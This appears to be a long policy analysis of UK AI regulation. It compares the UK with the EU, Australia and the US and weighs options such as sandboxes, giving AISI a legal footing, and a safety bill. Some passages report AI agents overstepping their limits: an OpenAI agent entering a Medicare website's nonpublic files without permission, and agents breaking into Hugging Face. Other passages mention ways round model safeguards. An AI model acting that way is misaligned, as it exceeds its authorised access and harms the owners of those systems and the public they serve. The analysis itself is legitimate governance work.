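The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, asked ministers to fund regulators' AI skills and to make regulators report every year on how they had enabled growth through AI. It also suggested that, if the evidence showed a need for a more radical step, a central body with a higher tolerance for risk could license trials of AI products, override sector rules for those trials, and take on the liability.

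That October, DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) sought evidence on a milder version, a "cross-economy sandbox". In this kind of supervised trial, the government or a regulator temporarily changes rules that obstruct a product. According to the law firm Wiggin, rules on consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property would be among the "red lines" that no trial could cross. The call for evidence closed in January 2026. When asked in June whether the government would publish a response, Narayan still described the Lab in conditional terms, as something that "would be".

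Suppose the hospital's diagnostic tool runs on a model that changes every month, and the device rules require fresh evidence after each significant change. The Lab might let one hospital use the updated tool for six months without the full reassessment, provided that a doctor checked every suggestion and the MHRA saw the results. Even this would depend on how ministers define the red line on safety. If the red lines are as broad as they sound, the Lab could not waive most of the rules that matter.

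There are three arguments that such trials weaken oversight. Patients in the trial would have less protection than patients in hospitals outside it. Staff who supervise the trial are unavailable for other inspections. And a regulator that has helped bring a product to market may be slower to find fault with it later.

Supporters can reply that regulators learn about AI by watching it work. The FCA has run a sandbox since 2016, and the MHRA opened one for AI medical devices, the AI Airlock, in 2024. In *What the AI Growth Lab gets right*, the Royal Statistical Society agrees that a cross-economy lab would spread learning between sectors, but it thinks the Lab misses the largest barriers to using AI, which it says are skills shortages and poorly prepared data. The trade body techUK adds in *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* that successful pilots could lead to permanent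 changes in the rules.

The argument about expertise is persuasive for trials that regulators run themselves, though the existing sandboxes suggest that much of the learning can happen without suspending the law. It is weaker for the other option in the call for evidence, a single government-run Lab, because the experience would build up in a department rather than in the bodies that later enforce the rules. The plans are also oddly unbalanced, since ministers have considered giving a central body the power to suspend a sector's rules for an AI product but have not proposed a body that could assign a regulator to a risk that no sector's rules cover.

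### What money and cooperation could fix

At the February hearing, the EHRC, the ICO and Ofcom said that the law against AI discrimination was largely in place but that they lacked capacity. They wanted stronger coordination and opposed a single super-regulator. They are probably right about discrimination, though regulators have an interest in asking for money and keeping their remits. Restoring the EHRC's budget to its 2012 value would cost about £9 million a year, slightly less than the one-off sum that ministers spread across every regulator in 2024.

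| Problem | What money or cooperation could do now | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A job applicant cannot afford to challenge a biased hiring tool | The EHRC could support more cases and investigate more employers | Routine inspection of hiring would still be nobody's job |
| The ICO has seldom examined how developers train models | More technical staff could open more investigations | The ICO could look only at the use of personal data |
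| Six regulators each hold a few complaints about one model | A shared database could reveal the pattern | Nobody could necessarily make the developer fix the model for everyone |
| Two regulators are investigating the same product | They could share experts and agree who leads | Legal limits on passing on confidential evidence |
| A developer will not let AISI test a model | Better facilities might make testing more attractive | The developer could still refuse |

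Even new powers would depend on skilled staff. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants legislation, also warned that the government cannot manage AI safety without assembling people with the right skills. A law that let an inspector demand a model's test results would achieve little if nobody at the regulator could interpret them.

But some of the failures described earlier had little to do with money. Even with twice the budget, Ofcom could not have investigated the illegal images that people were making in Grok's standalone app.

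## What do other countries' choices show?

Many other governments have also assigned AI to existing regulators. The broadest evidence comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which covers jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own. Most rely on existing public bodies, and very few impose binding duties on the companies that build the models. The EU imposes such duties, Australia now plans to, and the United States has found another way to control developers without a new federal law.

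### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

The sample is the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, Kenya, Peru and the UK. A jurisdiction qualified if no company headquartered there had trained a model using 10²⁶ or more computing operations, roughly the threshold in California's law for a frontier model. The UK presumably qualified because Google DeepMind, though headquartered in London, belongs to an American company.

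Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 the researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and unpassed bills, working from the original texts. They kept a document if it defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or dealt with a danger specific to such models. This left 101 "instruments", in which they looked for provisions of four kinds:

- assessing risks serious enough to affect a whole sector or society
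- testing models, or checking claims about them
- banning particular uses or abilities, and watching for breaches
- reporting serious incidents.

They found 382 provisions and recorded who had to do what and with what legal force. Language models proposed many of the entries, but a researcher checked each one, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

Regulating these models by sector is common. Of the 101 instruments, 25 deal with a single sector, and they contain 97 of the 382 provisions. Finance has the most, with 21. The study lists 144 public bodies with a role, and 113 of them existed before they took on work on AI. But only 22% of the provisions are binding, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

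Schwab and colleagues explain well why sector regulators are useful. None of the five financial instruments in the study creates a statutory duty. But a bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions about it at their next meeting, while a company that ignores a ministry's general advice may hear nothing more. A financial regulator can therefore get results without waiting for a new law, but only from the firms it supervises. Only four of the 97 sectoral provisions concern evaluating the model itself, three in Singapore and one in the CMA's review of foundation models, and none of the four is enforceable. Sector regulators commonly share the FCA's trouble with general-purpose chatbots.

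The number of rules a country has published says little about their force, as four of the twenty show:

| | Instruments | Provisions | Binding provisions | Does any binding provision fall on a model's developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16 | 44 | 12 | No |
| Japan | 5 | 25 | 0 | No |
| India | 9 | 20 | 1 | No |
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 8 | Yes |

Britain's 12 binding provisions are all in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body like AISI, but only the EU's can act on its findings.

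Schwab and colleagues state in their summary that no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU places a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. South Korea may be an exception, because the detailed findings list Article 30 of its AI Framework Act as a binding evaluation duty that applies to whoever built the model. Whether or not South Korea is counted, Britain is among the large majority of the sample that imposes no such duty.

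These counts do not measure safety or strictness. The researchers generally made one record for each section of a document, so a long-winded document scores higher than a short one. They did not check whether anyone obeys the rules. Japan has no binding provisions, yet a Japanese expert told them that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The EU was also likely to score well because the researchers based their categories partly on its AI Act.

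A bigger problem for the UK is that the study leaves out general laws not aimed at AI, including data protection law. The ICO used data protection law to get documents from Snap, and Italy's regulator used it to get ChatGPT taken offline there. The study therefore understates what a country like Britain can already do.

The popularity of the sector approach does not show that it works. The researchers found no body in the twenty jurisdictions they sampled that was responsible for combining reports about several models, or about several uses of one model. If a fault in a model led to a few complaints in each of six sectors, it could go unnoticed in all twenty jurisdictions.

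The next table compares the UK's position in early December 2026 with that of three places that have had to deal with developers more directly.

| | UK | EU | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a law on the models themselves? | No | Yes | No, but ministers plan a regulator | Not at federal level |
| Can a public body insist on testing a model? | No | Yes, since August 2026 | No | Testing is officially voluntary |
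| Must a developer report a serious AI incident? | No general duty | Yes, for the most capable models | No, but ministers are planning for one | Not under federal law |
| Can a public body take a model off the market? | Not on general safety grounds | Yes, since August 2026 | Not on general safety grounds | It did so in June 2026, on disputed legal grounds |

### The European Union: duties on the model

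The EU's AI Act of 2024 has two main sets of rules. One covers high-risk uses, such as hiring. The other covers general-purpose models, however people use them, and has no British equivalent.

Under the EU's AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model (a "provider" in the Act) must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, although a developer can argue that its model is an exception. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce risks such as cyber attacks and loss of human control. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay".

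South Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and adds two further conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the stricter duties in the EU but not in South Korea. Neither threshold is obviously right, and developers who sell in both places have to deal with both.

The EU duties began in August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, access and evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and have the model withdrawn from sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Because one office enforces the model rules for the whole EU, a developer cannot use the argument about national jurisdiction that defeated Italy's fine against OpenAI.

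The Commission has also opened three channels for complaints, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. One is for the public and another is for whistleblowers. The third lets a company that builds on a model complain that the developer has not met its duties, for instance on documentation. In Britain, a small software firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model can only ask the developer for the documents, but in the EU it can also ask a regulator to step in.

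The EU rules would do less about a model that confuses people with similar names. This fault is probably too ordinary to count as a systemic risk, so the developer's main duty would be to describe the model's limits accurately. The bank using the model would still have to discover the fault, and might still have to rely on its contract to get it fixed.

EU enforcement has started on a small scale. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. The most detailed instructions on managing systemic risk are in a code of practice that binds only the developers who sign it, and developers may do the required testing themselves. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Schwab and colleagues call its powers "post-market". If Schwab and colleagues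 are right, the EU is less able than it appears to prevent a release that nobody can reverse.

The agent incidents of July 2026 came just before the AI Office's powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. GovAI reports that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, so the notice may have come later or not reached Parliament. The AI Office has had its powers for only four months, too short a time to judge whether they make models safer.

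Meanwhile, the EU has postponed much of the rest of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, delays the rules for high-risk uses until December 2027, and until August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. It also removes the Commission's power to extend a code of practice to companies that have not signed it. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says their main effect is to give Brussels more time. Many member states were not ready anyway. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission who their contact point for enforcement was.

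The EU has delayed the AI Act's rules on uses of AI, the half of the Act closest to the British approach, but has kept to its timetable for the rules on models. One likely reason is that the model rules need one office to deal with a small number of developers, while the rules on uses need authorities in 27 countries to deal with thousands of organisations. The EU's experience gives reason for caution about broad AI laws, but is a much weaker argument against a law that covers only models.

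The Omnibus also tightened one rule by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026, six days before the British government opened its consultation on bringing more chatbots under the Online Safety Act.

Britain may benefit somewhat from the EU's rules without passing any of its own. If a developer retrains a model to satisfy the AI Office, British users will probably get the safer model too, because training a separate one for Britain would cost too much. Schwab and colleagues describe two views of how often this will happen. One is that the EU's code changes the model itself and so sets a standard for the world. The other is that it will mostly change the paperwork, which a developer can cheaply provide in one market and leave out in another. Either way, the test results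 go to Brussels, and no British regulator has a right to see them. Some models also reach European users late or not at all, which may be a result of the EU's rules.

### Australia: existing law and the Medicare portal

Australia made a choice much like Britain's. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government set aside an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and chose to rely mainly on existing laws and regulators. Schwab and colleagues found 45 Australian provisions on general-purpose AI, and all the binding ones were sectoral. Australia's AI safety institute, like AISI, has no enforcement powers.

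In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed without permission an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent entered both public and nonpublic files, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). OpenAI has said this was unintentional. The government learned of the incident only in September, when OpenAI reported it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

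Australia had laws on hacking and data breaches in June. But its privacy law, like Britain's, puts the duty to report a breach mainly on the organisation that holds the data, which cannot report a breach it has not noticed. If an agent gets into a system but exposes no personal data, the law may not require a report. The company running the agent can more easily find out what the agent did, but Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty on developers to report serious AI incidents anywhere in their sample outside the EU.

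On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a dedicated AI safety regulator with "significant penalties", and is considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent harm. New laws could begin in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

Some headlines made Australia's plan for AI incident reporting sound more definite than the review did. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation as "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government published the recommendations but not the findings, so outsiders cannot check whether the proposed duties match what went wrong.

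The government was also part of the problem. Pearlman's *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that the breach exposed gaps in Australia's cyber defences, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts later revealed delays in Canberra. An AI regulator would not by itself make a government website harder to break into or make officials pass on a warning faster.

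Even so, the Australian case is good evidence that existing law can leave a government uninformed. Less than a year after choosing to rely on existing law, the government decided that it was not enough. The case is weaker evidence for the rest of the plan, because it was one incident with minor effects and governments often announce new regulators after an embarrassment.

The EU's reporting duty might not have applied to it either, because only serious incidents must be reported. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report a near miss in any of the twenty jurisdictions. Australia's review suggests covering "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", whether or not they cause serious harm. If Australia adopts that wording, its reporting duty could be broader than the EU's.

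Much the same could happen in Britain. If an agent got into an NHS statistics website, the NHS body might have to report the intrusion within 24 hours under the cyber security bill, but only once it had noticed. The bill would not require the developer to tell anyone unless ministers used the new AI clause to create that duty.

### The United States: a strong power borrowed from export law

The United States has no federal law on AI models, and President Trump's administration had promised not to interfere with the industry. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models and expressly ruled out using it to create a licensing system. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users and restored access on 1 July.

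An export law had removed two of the world's most capable models from use worldwide. No British regulator could have done this on safety grounds, and neither could the EU's AI Office, because its powers would not take effect for another seven weeks. If the British bank's mortgage assistant had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped working too, and the FCA could only have asked the bank for its backup plan.

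Whether the order was lawful depends partly on whether a company exports something when its model answers a foreigner's question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this is unclear. US rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Handing over a model's weights would probably count, but an ordinary user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The department itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

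The department's best argument is probably about distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Access might then amount to slowly handing over the technology. But according to the essay, the rules don't apply similar reasoning to ordinary software. Giving a foreign national in the United States a program in machine-readable form is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

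The order had another weakness. The rule it cited concerns military intelligence in listed countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to all foreigners, including those from Britain. The essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

These doubts made little difference at the time, because Anthropic complied and the models were available again within three weeks. A power written for another purpose can be very strong in an emergency if the company obeys first and challenges the order later. But a government cannot always count on that, and a developer that expected to win in court might keep its model on sale.

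The episode also made it hard for companies to know what the government would allow. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the decision as arbitrary. A report from Amazon about a way round the model's safeguards apparently prompted the decision, which did not follow any formal test or agreed threshold. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and gave officials the partners' names. The company said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (RANE (2026)). The administration approved a wider launch on about 8 July.

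OpenAI was under no public legal order, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, argues that the threat made the voluntary framework voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached much the same view by 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

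The public has not been able to read the rules. The order to Anthropic was a confidential letter that became public only because Bloomberg published it four days later. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) writes that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters directly to AISI, which had lost access to new American models for 17 days that autumn.

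The administration has a reasonable defence. Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in software unusually well, and Congress had not provided a better tool. In the Center for American Progress article, which he also wrote, Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to one administration deciding in secret, with no published standard and no clear route of appeal. He also worries that it could favour friendly companies, a fair concern because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic.

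The United States had no federal law on AI models in June 2026, and the uncertainty was considerable. British ministers have often argued that such a law could itself create uncertainty and discourage investment. California had a law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it did not govern what the Commerce Department could do. A federal statute might have been slower to use, but Anthropic and its customers would have known beforehand what could lead to a withdrawal and how to challenge it.

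Britain could not easily copy the American method. The Commerce Department was dealing with an American company whose offices, staff and main investors were within its reach. A British minister could at most restrict a foreign model's use in Britain, and only under an existing power. Under *Padfield*, a court could strike down an order that used a power, such as one over exports, to deal with a danger Parliament had never meant that power to cover.

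## Should Parliament give a body power over the models themselves?

Because of *Padfield*, ministers could hold back a dangerous model only if Parliament had written a power for that purpose. Two parliamentary committees want a new body with power over developers. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on 6 December 2026, mainly because he thought Britain could lose access to the most advanced models as a result.

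### The case for regulating only uses

British governments have long preferred narrow rules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of the UK's approach, traces this preference to 2016–2019, well before ChatGPT.

The best argument for it comes from four researchers in the United States who were not writing about Britain. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares general-purpose models with AI tools that each do one job, such as scoring loan applicants or screening tenants. Wherever people use single-purpose tools, they raise much the same worries about whether the decision is fair and whether the applicant can find out the reasons, so one rule can cover them all. A general-purpose model can score applicants too, but it also writes children's stories, legal documents and computer code. The story might be unsuitable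 for a child, the legal document might cite an invented case, and the code might let in a hacker. A rule about the model could hardly address all of these problems specifically.

The uses do share the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. Regulators like these properties because they are easy to measure, but such measures are often poor guides to harm. Rules on the model therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". If Parliament ordered the Californian developer to make its model "safe and accurate", that would mean quoting the right exit charge for the bank's mortgage assistant and not missing a tumour for the hospital's tool. The developer would learn nothing useful about either from the order, and the FCA and the MHRA already have detailed rules for banks and medical devices.

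General-purpose models are also harder to test than tools built for one task. To check a tool that sorts CVs, an evaluator can hold back 1,000 past applications with known results, run the tool on them and count its mistakes. A second evaluator can repeat the test and should get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators use sets of questions that often don't resemble real use. If a regulator approved a model because it did well on such questions, the public might trust it more than they should.

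Most of the leading developers are also American or Chinese. Parliament cannot send inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco, and Narayan said in October that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island". British firms that build products on these models would bear much of the cost of a badly designed law. A new regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as AISI. Sector regulators already know their fields. Within four months of Ofcom finding a gap in the law over Grok, Parliament gave ministers a power to fill it.

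This case is strong for ordinary harms, which depend on use, but much weaker for dangerous capabilities. A model that can help an amateur make a poison is dangerous whether the amateur uses the developer's app, someone else's product or a downloaded copy. These uses share a specific harm, so it makes sense to look for it in the model itself. Testers can also set clear tasks. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI tools needed only five hours to beat the most difficult hacking test that AISI sets. AISI could learn this without knowing who would use the tools. A threshold based on computing power doesn't have to measure harm either, if it is used only to choose which models to test.

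Wang and colleagues also think governments need new tools, beyond what Britain has now, because oversight designed for single-purpose products loses much of its value with general-purpose models. They want regulators to consider the whole "risk chain" behind a harm, which for poisons might include the companies that sell the ingredients. Their paper is a good reason to be wary of vague rules on models, but it doesn't show that existing law is enough.

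### Reynolds, Byrne and the terms of sale

In September the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient, or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. Reynolds gave a fairly clear answer in a BBC interview on 6 December, when he said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no single country could pass such a law on its own. He worried that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also argued that a country with rules but no AI companies was no better off than one with the companies and no rules. It was "not as easy" as to "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Officials had a narrower worry, that AISI could lose its early access to American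 models if there were a new regulator, as Constantin reports, citing The Guardian.

Others in government had sounded more favourable to testing. Shortly before the interview, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for testing before release to become the norm, and Burnham told MPs that independent experts should check how developers manage risks. In January 2025 the Labour government had promised to consult soon on binding rules, SCL reported.

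Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law. Foreign manufacturers of medical devices already have to meet British rules and appoint a UK representative, and Parliament could similarly require AI developers to submit their models for testing before selling access to them.

The developer might decide, as Reynolds fears, that the British market was not worth the trouble. But that is hard to reconcile with his point about having no one to regulate. If a British law could drive a developer away, it must be able to affect that developer.

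The loss would still be serious. An attacker abroad could use the missing model against a British hospital while those defending the hospital's network had to use an older one. Byrne's terms of sale would also have little effect on a model that a foreign developer runs only in its own laboratory, or on one that anyone can download.

Reynolds's point about acting alone is a good argument for an international agreement. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, also sees the presidency as a chance to lead, but thinks Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Getting that support could take years. A treaty doesn't change British law until Parliament legislates, so a British body would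 probably still need new powers to carry it out.

Microsoft disagrees with Reynolds about testing. *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), which it published, argues that governments should test the most advanced models before release, and that "it is time to make that testing mandatory". Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and sells access to frontier models in Britain, so ministers might fear losing it, yet it is asking for the duty Reynolds rejects. This weakens his argument a little. But Microsoft could still object to the particular test Britain designs, and it can afford compliance costs that might hurt smaller rivals.

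### What the study of delayed releases shows

The best evidence on access is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers found that 11% of releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, as did 7% in the UK. They used public sources to judge the most likely reason in each case.

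Seven per cent of 375 releases is about 26 in eight years. The figure combines late and missing models, and gives minor models the same weight as leading ones. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, although businesses there could use it through the API as soon as Americans could. Meta had the worst record, with about 15% of its releases late or missing in the UK and 26% in the EU. Delays have generally become rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model was late or missing in the UK or the EU.

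GovAI tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

This is decent evidence that regulation can delay models, but weaker evidence of how often it did. Companies don't have to explain a late launch, and a company whose product isn't ready may prefer to blame the law. Euronews (2026) notes that technology companies increasingly cite EU rules as the main reason for delays. The researchers also could not observe when the same models would have launched in Britain under different laws.

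Data protection law caused the most trouble, especially its rules on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules on models had applied for only ten of the 96 months they studied, and nobody could yet enforce them. The researchers cautioned that enforcement might create new barriers (Figueiredo, 2026).

Britain had no AI law in any of these years, so such a law cannot have caused the 7%. A country can miss out on models without passing one, as Britain did under the system Reynolds was defending. The figure still gives him some support, because it suggests that legal risk makes developers hesitate.

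Comparing the EU with the UK is more useful because their data protection laws are similar. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays probably because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, a new British regulator could avoid some delays by publishing clear requirements early.

The study does not measure AISI's early access, which is what officials fear losing. A developer could keep launching on time in Britain and still stop showing AISI its models in advance. AISI has already lost that access once, for 17 days this autumn, because of a White House request rather than any British law. GovAI thinks American national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier to European access than regulation.

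The access argument is therefore a reasonable objection to a broad or unclear law, but a much weaker one to a duty to submit a few of the most capable models for testing. Comparing launches in the EU before and after August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, should provide better evidence.

### Writing the principles into law

The mildest proposal, suggested in the 2023 white paper, would place a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the five principles. The Commons science committee of the time also proposed a law. The law firm commentary *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, from Gilbert + Tobin, calls that proposal "modest" because it essentially put the government's existing approach into legislation.

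Under such a duty, the EHRC would have to consider safety, transparency and the other principles when deciding what to do about hiring software. If it ignored them, a court could make it decide again. The duty would help the regulators who said they had no statutory basis for considering the principles.

The duty would not give regulators any new way to act on their conclusions. If a model confused people with similar names in six fields, six regulators would have to consider the problem, and they might still be unable to make the developer fix it. The duty would take few resources, but it would do very little to govern general-purpose models.

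### Widening perimeters case by case

Another option is to extend a regulator's perimeter whenever a gap appears. Parliament has started to do this for Ofcom on chatbots, and Mills has raised the possibility for the FCA. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists targeted changes for known risks as one of five approaches that it thinks Britain may need to combine.

Health is an obvious candidate. Parliament could keep the intended-purpose test for most products but add a rule for chatbots that many people use for diagnosis, whatever the developer intended. The MHRA could then make the developer test how its model answers questions about chest pain, and report serious errors. The rule would avoid most of the shallowness that Wang and colleagues criticise, because it concerns one use. It would also apply to the company that can change the model.

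Widening perimeters is slow, and Parliament tends to act after a scandal. Ofcom wrote its letter about chatbots 25 months before ministers opened the consultation on using their new power. Separate rules could also conflict. The FCA might want a developer to keep its users' conversations about pensions as evidence in case someone complains, while the ICO wants it to delete them. Wider perimeters would not help with the poison either, because that danger doesn't fall within any sector.

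### A legal footing for AISI

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes making AISI an independent arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day. AISI would advance the science of testing, promote common international methods, and support outside assessments of models and of developers' safety practices. The think tank does not want AISI to become a regulator.

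AISI has no statute of its own, so ministers can move it, as they did in July 2026, or change its priorities without a vote in Parliament. Independence would limit that control and make it easier for AISI to publish findings that embarrassed ministers or a company whose investment they wanted.

But independence would not give AISI access to any models, and would not have prevented the loss of access in September. Parliament could go further and give AISI a right to test every frontier model before it is sold in Britain. AISI would then have access to models, at least from developers who wanted to sell there. It would still have no power to act on its findings, so a developer could launch a model despite AISI's warning.

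### A safety bill and a separate regulator

One of the ten gaps the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies is the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment. It wants an AI safety bill, with a regulator separate from AISI that could halt a model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights started from different concerns, including discrimination, privacy and people's right to a remedy, but it also wants a new oversight body to regulate the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

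Suppose the Californian developer plans to launch its next model in Britain in June. Under a safety bill, it might have to give AISI the model and its own test results in April. In May, AISI finds that a simple trick gets the model to help with poisons despite its safeguards. AISI tells the regulator, which orders the developer to delay the launch until it has fixed the problem. The developer can appeal to a tribunal. In the meantime, the bank and the hospital keep using the old model.

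Keeping the regulator separate would only partly protect AISI's relationship with developers. If AISI's findings could lead to an order halting a launch, developers' lawyers would treat its scientists as inspectors even if they had no such legal role, so the officials' fear about early access is reasonable. Parliament could reduce the problem by letting AISI run early voluntary tests and barring the regulator from using the results unless they revealed an immediate danger.

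The regulator could halt sales in Britain, but it could not stop training abroad or recall a model that people had already downloaded. If the bill covered only severe dangers, as the strictest EU rules do, the regulator could not deal with the model that confuses similar names.

### A duty to prevent harm

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The human rights committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

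Due diligence normally requires a developer to look for risks and deal with those it finds, so one that tested its model carefully but missed something would have done its duty. A duty to prevent harm sounds stricter. If courts read it literally, any harm would breach it. No widely used technology could meet that standard, so Parliament would have to soften the duty.

Britain already has a law of this kind in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Employers have to think about the risks in their own workplaces, because the Act does not list every dangerous machine. Inspectors can order changes or prosecute. A similar duty on developers would not need a computing-power threshold, so it would be less likely to go out of date.

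This proposal best fits the model that confuses similar names. Once the bank told the developer about the fault, the developer could probably fix it, and the correction would reach all six fields.

But Wang and colleagues' criticism applies most strongly here. Unlike a factory owner, who can walk around the factory, a developer cannot see most of the ways people use its model. If it had to prevent every foreseeable harm, it might make the model refuse all questions about medicines or debt. Parliament could avoid this by limiting the duty to faults that only the developer can correct and dangers the model poses whoever uses it. It would also have to name an enforcer, or the courts would have to work out what the duty meant after people had been harmed.

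### Clearer liability

Both committees also criticise the law on who pays when AI causes harm. At present, a victim often has to prove that the developer was careless. Parliament could instead require courts to presume that the developer was at fault unless it proved that it had tested the update properly. It could also stop developers from using contracts to pass their liability on to small firms.

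The developer would then have a good reason to test its updates and keep the records, and the same rule would apply in every field without a new regulator.

The incentive might still be weak. Suppose the mix-up costs 10,000 people £300 each. The total is £3 million, but hardly anyone would pay a lawyer to recover £300. The developer would pay a significant amount only if victims could claim together or use a free ombudsman like the one in finance. Someone would also have to notice that 10,000 small losses had the same cause. Clearer rules also wouldn't make liability much use against rare catastrophes.

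### The proposals against the five tests

| Proposal | Legal reach over whoever can fix the problem | Access to information | Ability to act before harm | Capacity to act | A named body responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on regulators to consider the principles | No change | No change | Little change | More work for the same staff | No change |
| Wider perimeters, case by case | Good within each new perimeter | Good within each new perimeter | Possible, if Parliament acts in time | Every regulator needs AI experts | Yes for each use, but nobody for dangers outside every sector |
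| Legal footing for AISI | None over developers | Good only if Parliament adds a right to test | AISI can warn but not stop a launch | Helps protect the expertise Britain has | Yes for testing, but not for acting on the results |
| Safety bill with a separate regulator | Good for models sold in Britain, poor for open models from abroad | Strong | Strong for launches in Britain | Needs new staff, whom AISI may also want | Yes |
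| Duty on developers to prevent harm | Good in principle, harder to enforce abroad | Depends on the enforcer's powers | Encourages precautions | Depends on the enforcer | Only if Parliament names one |
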